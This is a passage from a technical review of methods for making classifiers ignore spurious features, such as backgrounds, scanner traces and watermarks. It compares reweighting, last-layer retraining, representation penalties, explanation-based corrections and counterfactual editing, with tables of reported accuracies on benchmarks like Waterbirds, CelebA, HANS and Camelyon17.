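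The balanced data came from each benchmark's validation set, the part set aside for choosing settings. DFR kept all of the smallest group and cut the others to the same size at random, trained on ten such selections, and averaged the resulting weights. The table compares DFR with other methods on four benchmarks. One of them, CivilComments, contains online comments to classify as toxic or not, and its spurious features are mentions of groups such as women or Muslims.

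| Worst-group accuracy | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Equal groups by discarding data | Training and validation | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | Validation only | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

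DFR roughly matches Group DRO without using group labels for the training set. Its average accuracy was 0.7 points lower than that of ordinary training on MultiNLI and 3.9 to 4.9 points lower on the other three datasets.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining the last layer had sometimes worked even on unbalanced data. They found large improvements when the new data had better group balance than the training data, and none when the balance was the same. Their experiments didn't support their initial hypothesis that retraining helped because of a side effect of how networks compress their training examples.

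They also found that methods without group labels succeed mostly because they indirectly balance the groups. In CelebA, for example, blond women make up 14% of the pictures and blond men 1%. Giving blond and non-blond people equal weight raises the share of blond men to 3.3%. That is still far below the 25% each of the four groups would have if they were balanced, and Hill and colleagues report that DFR with true group labels still performs best.

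DFR can only use features that the network has already learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that showed a simple digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network learned the difference between cars and trucks too poorly for a new last layer to recover it. They also tried to make an ImageNet network classify objects by shape instead of texture. Retraining the last layer on pictures without their original textures raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%. DFR probably wouldn't have helped much with the infrared images of prostate tissue either, because the network had hardly learned the tissue's structure.

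### Making the representation independent of the feature

With few exceptions in the data, a network can still pick up the background by chance after reweighting. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, therefore add a penalty on the network's *representation*, the list of numbers it computes before the final classification. Training minimises

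weighted loss + α × MMD²(representations on water, representations on land),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. It looks for the function, within a broad class, whose average differs most between the two sets, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical.

The penalty must use the same weights as the loss. Without weighting, if waterbirds make up 98% of the images on one background and 2% on the other, requiring equal shares of "waterbird" answers on both limits accuracy to 52% (see the discussion of independence conditions). After weighting, waterbirds make up 50% on each background, so a classifier that uses only the bird can meet the requirement without losing accuracy.

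Makar and colleagues tested this on CheXpert, with sex as the spurious feature. In the training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. The table shows AUC averaged over five random splits of the data.

| Training method | Test data with the same correlation | Test data without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
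| Penalty applied within each diagnosis, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Applying the penalty within each diagnosis is also correct in theory, because the disease affects the image and not the reverse. Makar and colleagues suspect this version did worse because it splits each small batch of training images further, leaving too few to compare. They also found that a network can satisfy the penalty on training data but not on new data. Their selection procedure therefore rejects any model whose penalty on held-out data differs significantly from zero, then picks the most accurate of the rest.

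This method assumes z takes one of two values. Puli and colleagues developed *nuisance-randomized distillation* (NURD) for features too complex to sort into groups. In their X-ray experiment, z is the border of the image, which shows no lung. Almost no two borders are identical, so they train a biased model to predict the label from the border and use its output as p(y | z). If this model memorised its examples, it would give every correct label a probability of 1, and all images with the same label would get the same weight. Puli and colleagues avoid this by estimating each example's weight with a model trained on other examples.

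NURD also handles inputs that mix the core and spurious features. Suppose a model receives two measurements, x₁ = y − z + noise and x₂ = y + z + noise. Both help predict y even in balanced data, but their relation to y changes whenever z's relation to y changes. Their sum is 2y + noise, which doesn't involve z. To find such combinations, NURD penalises information about z that the label and the representation together contain. In a simulation of this kind, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model fell from 84% to 39% when the correlation between y and z reversed. On the same reversed data, NURD scored 58%, close to the 62% of the best stable linear combination.

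They also tested it on images, again reversing the correlation between training and test. Always guessing one class would score 50%.

| Task | What stood for the spurious feature | Ordinary training, before and after reversal | NURD, before and after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | The most intense pixel | 90%, 10% | 75%, 75% |
| Birds | The outer edge of the photograph | 91%, 66% | 85%, 83% |
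| Pneumonia | The outer edge of the X-ray | 89%, 37% | 75%, 61% |

Recording the border takes no extra work, so the method can work without anyone labelling backgrounds or scanners. But the result for pneumonia is modest. The images came from two collections, and scanners leave traces all over an image, only some of which the border may capture. A version of NURD that trained on artificially generated images did much worse, scoring 41% on the reversed X-rays.

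### How exact the description should be

In text, a program can compute many spurious features directly. Language models trained on MultiNLI, for example, tend to assume that one sentence follows from another if the two share most of their words. The HANS test set contains pairs where this fails, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) compared three descriptions of this problem.

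He et al. first train a biased model on a limited description of each pair. They then train the main model so that the product of the two models' probabilities fits the labels, and afterwards use the main model alone. An example has almost no effect on the main model's training if the biased model gives the right label a probability near 1, and has its usual effect if the biased model gives all three labels equal probability.

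The table gives accuracy on ordinary pairs and, for HANS, the F1 score for pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first. F1 combines the share of these pairs that the model identifies with the share of its "does not follow" answers that are correct.

| What the biased model received | Ordinary accuracy | HANS: words rearranged | HANS: second sentence is a stretch of the first | HANS: second sentence is a clause of the first | HANS average |
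|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biased model | 84.5% | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 | 6.7 |
| The second sentence only | 84.3% | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 | 48.1 |
| The words of both, without their order | 82.1% | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Hand-made features, such as shared words and negation | 81.7% | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 | 57.7 |

The slides *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) give 36.4 as the average score without a biased model, but the scores in the original paper average 6.7. The improvement was therefore much larger than the slides indicate, even with the generic descriptions.

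The most exact description, the hand-made features, gave the best average but lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.8 points. This is early evidence that more exact knowledge helps more, though not on every test. The hand-made features did worst of the three on rearranged words. Another test added an irrelevant phrase containing "not". For pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, the hand-made features raised F1 from 2.4 to only 4.3, while the unordered words raised it to 17.9.

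Deleting the examples that the biased model got right worked badly. With the hand-made features, ordinary accuracy fell to 51.7% because many of the deleted examples also contained useful information.

### What the methods guarantee

The guarantee for reweighting concerns a family of settings in which only the feature's relation to the label changes:

p(y) × p_setting(z | y) × p(x | y, z).

The label frequencies p(y) and the distribution of inputs within each group p(x | y, z) stay the same. Makar and colleagues call a predictor *risk-invariant* if its expected loss is the same in every such setting. They prove that the best predictor on the balanced distribution uses only the core features and has the lowest loss of all risk-invariant predictors. The proof assumes that the core features can be fully determined from the input and that every combination of label and spurious feature value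 occurs in training.

In the example used in the impossibility proof, the predictor based on the balanced distribution stays 90% accurate in every setting. Constructing that distribution requires more information than the inputs and labels, and here the recorded spurious feature provides it. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli and colleagues show that knowledge of the core features can be used instead. They corrupt those features in the input, for example by shuffling patches of an image, and train a biased model on the corrupted inputs to estimate the weights. This works if the corruption removes the core features but leaves the spurious one intact.

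The guarantee doesn't cover a new hospital whose scanner never appeared in training, or a disease that starts to look different on X-rays. It also doesn't cover a change in how common the disease is, although the developer can correct for this if the new rate is known. The best risk-invariant predictor may not be the best predictor in a particular setting. For example, the mixed bird classifier still does better wherever the backgrounds keep matching the birds.

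Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group on the training examples. The average loss on any mixture of the groups can't exceed the worst group's loss, so keeping that loss low protects against changes in the proportions of the groups, including changes in how common the labels are. But the worst group's loss can be much higher on new examples than on the training examples.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) aims for the best risk-invariant predictor at test time. In its example, a model infers people's occupations from their biographies, and gender is the spurious feature. A language model changes the names and pronouns in each biography and is supposed to leave everything else unchanged. The developer still has to know the spurious feature and all its possible values.

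### How many labels, and how accurate

The size of the smallest group matters more than the total number of labels. An annotator labelling the sex of randomly chosen people in CelebA would need about 10,000 pictures to find 100 blond men. Hair colour is already recorded, and about one in 15 blond people in the dataset is a man, so labelling only blond people would take about 1,500 pictures, plus a few hundred pictures of people with other hair colours.

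If only the validation set has group labels, Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using them to train the model, not just to tune its settings. Another method in their comparison uses these labels to guess the groups of the training examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR.

A few exceptions can matter a great deal even without special training. Larger pretrained language models reportedly did better on HANS, but they depended on training examples that contradict the word-overlap rule. Only 727 of MultiNLI's nearly 393,000 sentence pairs share most of their words without the second sentence following from the first.

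Mistakes in the labels distort the small groups most. Suppose the recorded background is wrong for a random 2% of the 1,000 bird photographs. About ten of the 490 waterbirds on water are then labeled "land", so the recorded group of waterbirds on land grows to about 20, half of which are really on water. After reweighting by these labels, 75% of the backgrounds still match the bird, instead of the intended 50%. Checking only the roughly 40 photographs recorded as exceptions would remove nearly all of this error.

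Group DRO may tolerate some errors of this kind. Sagawa and colleagues say their supplementary experiments suggest it can keep worst-group accuracy high even when the groups are imperfectly specified.

### Several recorded features at once

Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups. CivilComments has two labels and eight such features, each recording whether a comment mentions a particular identity. This gives 2 × 2⁸ = 512 groups, many of them empty or nearly so. The usual test on CivilComments therefore considers one feature at a time, which gives 16 overlapping groups, such as toxic comments that mention women. For DFR, Kirichenko and colleagues assign each comment to the smallest group that contains it. Hill and colleagues instead merge the features into one, which records whether a comment mentions any of the identities. This leaves four groups, but it can hide poor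 performance on comments that mention a particular identity.

Penalties also become more complicated. Makar and colleagues note that a feature with m categories requires m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, one for each pair, and suggest a different measure of dependence when m is larger. NURD can treat several features as one complex z, because a model estimates p(y | z) without counting groups. But the more features z contains, the more likely some combination occurs with only one label, and then no weighting can balance the labels for that combination.

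There is less evidence on combinations of spurious features than on single ones. Delzer and Bender treat one spurious feature at a time in their 2026 comparison, although they note that several can be active at once.

Reweighting to correct for one spurious feature can strengthen another. Suppose eight of the ten waterbirds on land come from a photographer who puts a name tag in the corner, and no other pictures have this tag. Before reweighting, the tag appears on 1.6% of the waterbirds. Afterwards, those eight pictures make up 40% of the waterbirds' total weight, so the tag becomes a useful shortcut. A developer can catch this by comparing how often every other recorded feature occurs with each label before and after reweighting.

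## Using an expert's judgement of individual cases

At level 3, the dataset has no column for the spurious feature, but an expert, like the radiologist who notices the metal token, can tell when a model is right for the wrong reason. The developer has to put that judgement into a form usable in training. The expert can mark the irrelevant part of each image, name the concepts that should matter, sort the model's explanations into sound and unsound ones, or label edited images.

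### Marking irrelevant regions

A *mask* is a grid the size of the image, with 1 at each irrelevant pixel and 0 elsewhere. An early method, often called "right for the right reasons", penalises a model for being sensitive to the masked pixels. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, describe its objective, which with gradients as the measure of sensitivity is

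minimise over θ: Σₙ ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) + λ Σₙ ‖mₙ ⊙ ∂f(xₙ; θ)/∂xₙ‖² + ½β‖θ‖².

The first term is the usual loss. In the second, the gradient ∂f/∂x is how much the output changes for a small change in each pixel, and ⊙ multiplies each pixel's gradient by its mask value. If the output rises by 3 per unit of brightness in a token pixel and by 2 in a lung pixel, the token pixel adds 3² = 9 to the penalty and the lung pixel adds nothing, because its mask value is 0. The third term keeps the parameters small, which makes the model smoother.

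The penalty applies only at the training images, so a model can avoid it and still rely on a masked pixel. Suppose a masked pixel z is always 0 or 1 in training, and the model's output includes the term 3z² − 2z³. The term's slope, 6z − 6z², is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero, but the term still rises from 0 to 1 when z does. Heo and colleagues prove for a simpler type of model that the penalty works away from the training points only if the model is very smooth, which can reduce accuracy.

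Their alternative changes the masked pixels during training and requires the right answer anyway:

minimise over θ: Σₙ { ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) + α × max over |ε| ≤ κ of ℓ(f(xₙ + ε ⊙ mₙ; θ), yₙ) }.

The maximum is over changes of up to κ in each masked pixel, and training uses the most harmful change it can find. This closes the loophole above if κ is at least 1. But the most harmful change is hard to find when the mask covers many pixels. Heo and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example that uses random changes instead of the worst ones. In it, D irrelevant features each reveal the label exactly, and one relevant feature reveals it with noise of variance 1/K. The fitted linear model gives the irrelevant features a combined weight of D/(D + K). If K = 10, this weight is 50% with 10 irrelevant features and 99% with 990.

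They therefore also combined the two methods. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, which for the digits and leaves means the class with the lowest accuracy.

| Training method | Digits next to a decoy | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Group DRO, with group labels instead of masks | 28.1% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
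| Worst-case changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

In the digit images, half of each picture was a simple decoy that revealed the label in training but matched a wrong label in the test. The leaf classifier had to work without using the nutrient solution behind the leaf, and the test images had a uniform colour in place of that background. In the skin images, about half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them.

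On the skin data, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. Worst-group accuracy doesn't reveal this drop. With both methods combined, accuracy was 69.6% on those harmless lesions and 70.4% on cancers. A clinic that worries most about missed cancers might therefore prefer the ordinary model.

Drawing a mask for every image is slow, though a program can do it if the feature is easy to recognise, like the coloured patches. Salient-Imagenet, a collection of 52,521 photographs with masks, used the activations of a network's units to extend human judgements to many images. On six of its classes, the gradient penalty lowered average accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while the combined method lowered it only to 94.6%. Masks also work only for features that occupy a region, so they can't isolate a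 scanner's effect on the whole image.

### Naming the concepts that should matter

An expert can instead name the concepts a prediction should be based on, such as bone spurs in an X-ray of an arthritic knee. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates these concepts from the image and then predicts the label from them alone. It can't use the scanner type unless the estimated concepts contain traces of it, but it also loses every useful sign that the expert left out. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model that had learned to use a deformed windpipe as a sign of chronic lung disease. The sign is medically relevant, but they expect most clinicians would leave it off their list.

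Their method lets the model use other features but makes these more expensive than the named concepts. Suppose the right answer is y = C + U, where C is a known concept and U is a useful sign that nobody named. The spurious feature S always equals C in training. Every model of the form (1 − t)C + U + tS then fits perfectly. The one with the smallest sum of squared weights has t = 0.5, so it fails when S stops matching C. Wang and colleagues add a multiple of this penalty to the loss:

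J = ‖θₓ‖₁ + √(‖θₓ‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²).

Here ‖θ_c‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights on the known concepts, and ‖θₓ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights on everything else. With t = 0.5, the penalty is 1.5 + √(1.5² + 0.5²) = 3.08. With t = 0, it is 1 + √(1² + 1²) = 2.41, so training favours the model that ignores S. The model still uses U if the penalty is weak enough, because dropping U would increase the error. Wang and colleagues choose the strongest penalty that does not significantly reduce accuracy on the validation data.

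This relies on two assumptions that nobody can test without knowing the spurious feature. The feature must not influence the concepts, and it must add nothing to the prediction once the concepts are known. Wang and colleagues first designed an experiment in which both assumptions held, using photographs of 200 bird species. The spurious feature was the amount of image noise, and the concepts were attributes such as beak colour.

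| What the model used | Accuracy while noise matches the species | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Concepts only | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Image and concepts, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Image and concepts, with the penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The advantage remained when they replaced many of the concepts with random numbers, but not when they replaced all of them. A second test involved detecting fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, with sex as the spurious feature. The concepts came from a network that detects enlarged hearts, because heart failure can cause fluid in the lungs. Sex still helped to predict the label once the concepts were known, so the second assumption failed. Every model did much worse when the correlation between sex and the label reversed, though the one with the penalty did best.

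### Finding the feature inside the network

A third way is to look for the spurious feature in the network's *activations*, the numbers that a layer computes for each image. This requires knowing which images in a sample have the feature. *Spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues used in their study of the tagged horse pictures, helps an expert to supply those labels:

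1. A program makes a heatmap for each image by tracing the model's score back through the layers to the pixels. Each unit passes its share back in proportion to what it received. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 8 and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to it, they get 6 and 2.
2. The program groups similar heatmaps. One group might highlight the horse and another the corner with the tag.
3. The expert decides which groups reflect a sound reason, and every image in a group gets the same label.

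The expert can therefore judge a few groups instead of thousands of images. Heatmaps from deeper layers also let the program separate features that overlap in the image, such as texture and colour.

*Class artifact compensation* (ClArC) uses these labels to find a direction v in the activations. Delzer and Bender describe a version in which v is the covariance between activations and labels divided by the variance of the labels. For a feature that is either present or absent, v equals the average activation of images with the feature minus the average activation of images without it. Both sets of images must come from the same class, or v will also reflect the difference between classes.

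One variant, *P-ClArC*, makes every image look the same along this direction. With v scaled to length 1, it replaces the activations a with

a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v,

where z is the average for images without the feature. If v = (0, 1) and z = (2, 1), an image at (3, 5) moves to (3, 1). Later layers can no longer use the second number to tell images apart. If the core feature lies partly along v, the model loses part of that too.

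Another variant, *RR-ClArC*, leaves the activations in place and retrains the model with the penalty

λ(∇ₐ[m·f(a)] · v)².

This is the mask penalty applied to an internal direction instead of masked pixels. The numbers in m determine which classes it applies to, so the model can still use a feature for a class where it is relevant, whereas P-ClArC removes the feature for all classes.

### Labelling edited images

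In *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), the expert only has to say what each picture shows. A *counterfactual* here is an image with a small, realistic edit that changes the model's answer. The method has six steps:

1. Train a classifier on the biased data in the ordinary way.
2. Train an image generator on the same data.
3. Use the generator to edit each image until the classifier changes its answer, while keeping the edit small and realistic.
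4. Have the expert label the edited image.
5. If the expert still sees the original class, add the edited image to the training data with its original label. If the expert agrees that the class has changed, discard it.
6. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset, and repeat the process if necessary.

Suppose a classifier detects smiles partly from a watermark that is bolder on most smiling faces. The generator may get the classifier to label an unsmiling face "smiling" by making only the watermark bolder. The expert sees that the face has not changed, and the picture joins the small group of unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, which weakens the correlation between bold watermarks and smiles. If an edit changes the mouth into a real smile, the developer discards the picture, because Delzer and Bender expect most such pictures to enlarge groups that are already large.

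The developer can track progress by *feedback accuracy*, the share of edits where the expert agrees that the class has changed. It should rise as the classifier learns to rely on the core feature, and measuring it requires no group labels. The method can also create examples for a group that was empty, which reweighting cannot do. But making the edits takes a lot of computation, which multiplies when there are many classes to switch between.

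### A comparison on 1,000 images

Delzer and Bender compared these methods in 2026 under conditions that suit a small medical project. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of images, which left only eight training images and two validation images in each of the two small groups. In the asymmetric versions, one class was split evenly and the other 98 to 2, so there was only one small group. The tasks were:

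- **Squares:** telling dark squares from bright ones, with the brightness of the background as the spurious feature.
- **Smiling:** detecting smiles in celebrity photographs, with the boldness of a watermark as the spurious feature.
- **Blond:** recognising blond hair, with sex as the spurious feature.
- **Camelyon17:** finding breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose images have different tints.
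- **Follicles:** judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, which depends on their cell layers but correlates with their size. This dataset has 1,507 images and kept its natural imbalance.

For each dataset, they trained one ordinary network and then tried to correct it with each method. The methods included Group DRO and DFR from level 2. Group DRO concentrates on the worst group, and DFR refits the last layer on balanced data. Each cell below gives the average of the four group accuracies, then the worst group's accuracy, both in percent. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

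| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
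| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
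| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and came second on two. Its advantage is plausible, because it was the only method that added new examples to the small groups, while the others used only the eight available.

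The exception is asymmetric Camelyon17, where CFKD left average accuracy unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause. The edited tissue images looked plausible to them, but they lacked the expertise to tell which ones still showed cancer. In a specialised field, a developer may therefore need the expert to diagnose a failure as well as to label the edited images.

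The comparison also favours CFKD because it benefited indirectly from balanced data that the other methods never saw. In place of a human expert, Delzer and Bender used a second network, the "oracle", which they trained on a version of the data with groups of equal size. A developer who had such data could simply train on it. A real expert could supply the knowledge without balanced data, but would have to label 4,000 pictures (four edits for each of 1,000 images) and would sometimes make mistakes.

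DFR's designers recommend fitting the new last layer on fresh data, but here it reused training images, usually 32 of them. In most cases the network already classified nearly all of these correctly, so DFR had few errors to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, the average rose by about ten points. Group DRO started from a trained network instead of from scratch. The low scores therefore don't contradict the much better results that both methods achieved on Waterbirds, where they had more exceptions to learn from.

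The ranking in the table also may not generalize, because all the networks had the same design and each task had only two classes. Bender led the original work on CFKD, so the study isn't a fully independent test of it.

### When a program guesses the groups

Delzer and Bender then repeated the experiment with group labels from SpRAy. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets, including both versions of Blond. The table shows average group accuracy with true group labels and then with SpRAy's.

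| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

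The labels were accurate only for simple features. On symmetric Squares, about three of the 1,000 labels were wrong. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to the small group of unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, but only 20% of them had bold watermarks. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender had to draw the groups by hand on a map of the heatmaps. They also knew what to look for, unlike a developer dealing with an unknown feature.

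In some of the cases where SpRAy failed, it may have found further spurious features. In Camelyon17, it grouped images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and in Blond, it often grouped them by background colour. There were no labels to test whether these features were spurious.

Several results improved with the worse labels, which suggests luck played a part. RR-ClArC gained seven points on symmetric Squares, although the labels were almost identical. The likely cause is how the settings were chosen. When a small group has only two validation images, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a poor model may look perfect by chance. The risk grows with the number of settings tried, and RR-ClArC had many. On Smiling, another of its 20 highest-ranked models would have done about as well as the best model with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images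 led to a worse choice. A developer with so few exceptions should use some of the expert's time to find more of them for validation.

### What the expert cannot see

An expert can correct only what an explanation reveals. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal faults by building models with known ones. The tasks were to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. To create the faults, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the feature to other images changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. To count as sound, a model had to change its answer this way less than 10% of the time for every feature.

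The study tested heatmaps, scores for the influence of named concepts, and lists of the most influential training images. When the tester knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, heatmaps usually highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps from models that did not rely on the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a radiologist who sees the tag highlighted may be seeing a false alarm. None of the heatmap methods reliably exposed the blurred background. The concept scores gave fewer false alarms, but they could reveal a feature only if someone had thought to test for it.

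Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The table shows their median answers. "Warned" participants had been told about possible spurious features.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
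|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more doubtful about the faulty model, but no group clearly rejected it without a warning. When warned, only the group that saw concept scores clearly rejected it. The participants were not specialists judging their own field, so radiologists might do better with X-rays. But expertise would not help them notice a feature that is missing from the images they review or that the explanation doesn't show.

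Explanations are therefore better for checking a suspected spurious feature than for discovering a new one. To check whether a model relies on a hospital tag, the developer should examine images that contain the tag and ask for explanations of the class associated with it. Edited images, as in CFKD, instead show a change that altered the model's answer. Their usefulness is limited by the quality of the generator, and someone must still recognise the change as irrelevant.

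### Reducing whatever the checked cases never used

Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider a developer who receives a finished model but not its training data. The model may recognise horses partly by a copyright tag. If none of the developer's own pictures has such a tag, every explanation looks sound and the expert approves them all. Their method, *explanation-guided exposure minimization* (EGEM), treats this approval as covering only the parts of the network that those pictures used. It multiplies the activation a of each internal unit by

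c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ),

where E[a²] is the mean squared activation on the checked data and λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, a unit with a mean square of 4 keeps 4/5 = 0.8 of its activation. A unit that was never active gets 0/1 = 0, so the model stops responding to it. If that unit detects copyright tags, they no longer affect the answer.

The formula is a compromise between two aims. In simplified form, c is the number that minimises

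E[a²](1 − c)² + λc².

The first term grows as the explanations on the checked data move away from the ones the expert approved. The second term grows with the model's sensitivity to the unit, regardless of the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives the formula for c.

One unit may serve both a sound purpose and an unsound one, so a second version, PCA-EGEM, applies the same formula to combinations of units. It finds these combinations with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them on the checked data. PCA-EGEM most strongly reduces the directions along which the activations hardly vary.

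Linhardt and colleagues tested this version on film reviews. They added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive reviews in the training data. When every test review ended with that sentence, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%. After PCA-EGEM, accuracy was 88.8% with the sentence and 90.1% without it. None of the 2,000 reviews used for the correction contained the sentence.

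PCA-EGEM was the only method to raise accuracy on skin images with a coloured patch by more than ten points. Retraining the whole network on clean images barely changed accuracy on the patched ones. If a feature never appears in the new data, it causes no errors there for ordinary training to correct.

But the formula cannot distinguish a spurious feature from a rare but useful one. Suppose a unit detects an unusual fracture and has an activation of 5 in 1% of the checked X-rays and 0 in the rest. Its mean square is 0.25, so with λ = 1 it keeps only 0.25/1.25 = 20% of its activation. If the sample contains no such fracture, the unit keeps none of its activation. Linhardt and colleagues found that small samples tended to reduce accuracy on clean data for this reason.

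In a test on celebrity photographs, the original model used shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. PCA-EGEM weakened this effect, and the model found more of the blond people among men and among people wearing neckties. But it found fewer among people wearing hats and in blurry pictures, where hair is hard to see and the model had relied on weaker clues that the correction removed. On a task with pictures of mountain bikes, where the spurious feature had only a small effect, none of the methods tested improved accuracy on images with that feature.

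The developer has to choose λ without seeing the spurious feature. Linhardt and colleagues suggest the strongest setting that lowers accuracy on the available data by no more than 1 to 5 percentage points, and they used 5 in most experiments. That limit applies to average accuracy, so a developer should check rare but important cases separately.

EGEM also preserves any spurious feature that is active in the checked data. In Waterbirds, every photograph has a background, so the units that respond to water would stay largely intact. The expert would have to notice that the model uses these units, and the developer would need one of the other methods to correct the model.

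## Using repeated measurements of the same thing

At level 4, nobody has to recognise or name the spurious feature. The developer collects invariant pairs, such as the same tissue sample under two microscopes or the same bird on two backgrounds, and assumes that whatever differs within a pair is irrelevant.

### Where pairs come from

The most direct way to get a pair is to measure the same object again. *SCORPION* (2025) describes 48 stained tissue slides, each scanned on five machines. Software aligned the scans, and ten regions from each slide gave 480 sets of five images that differ only in the scanner. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) uses 323 lung cancer specimens scanned on six devices. It uses only 54 of these to train the part of the model that counters scanner differences and keeps 224 for testing.

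Existing data may contain pairs, such as several photographs of one person. Otherwise, a developer can match similar examples, edit an image, or pair an image with an augmented copy. Editing and augmentation usually require knowing what to change, so using them loses the main advantage of this level. Data from several sites without matched objects need different methods.

### When the difference is relevant

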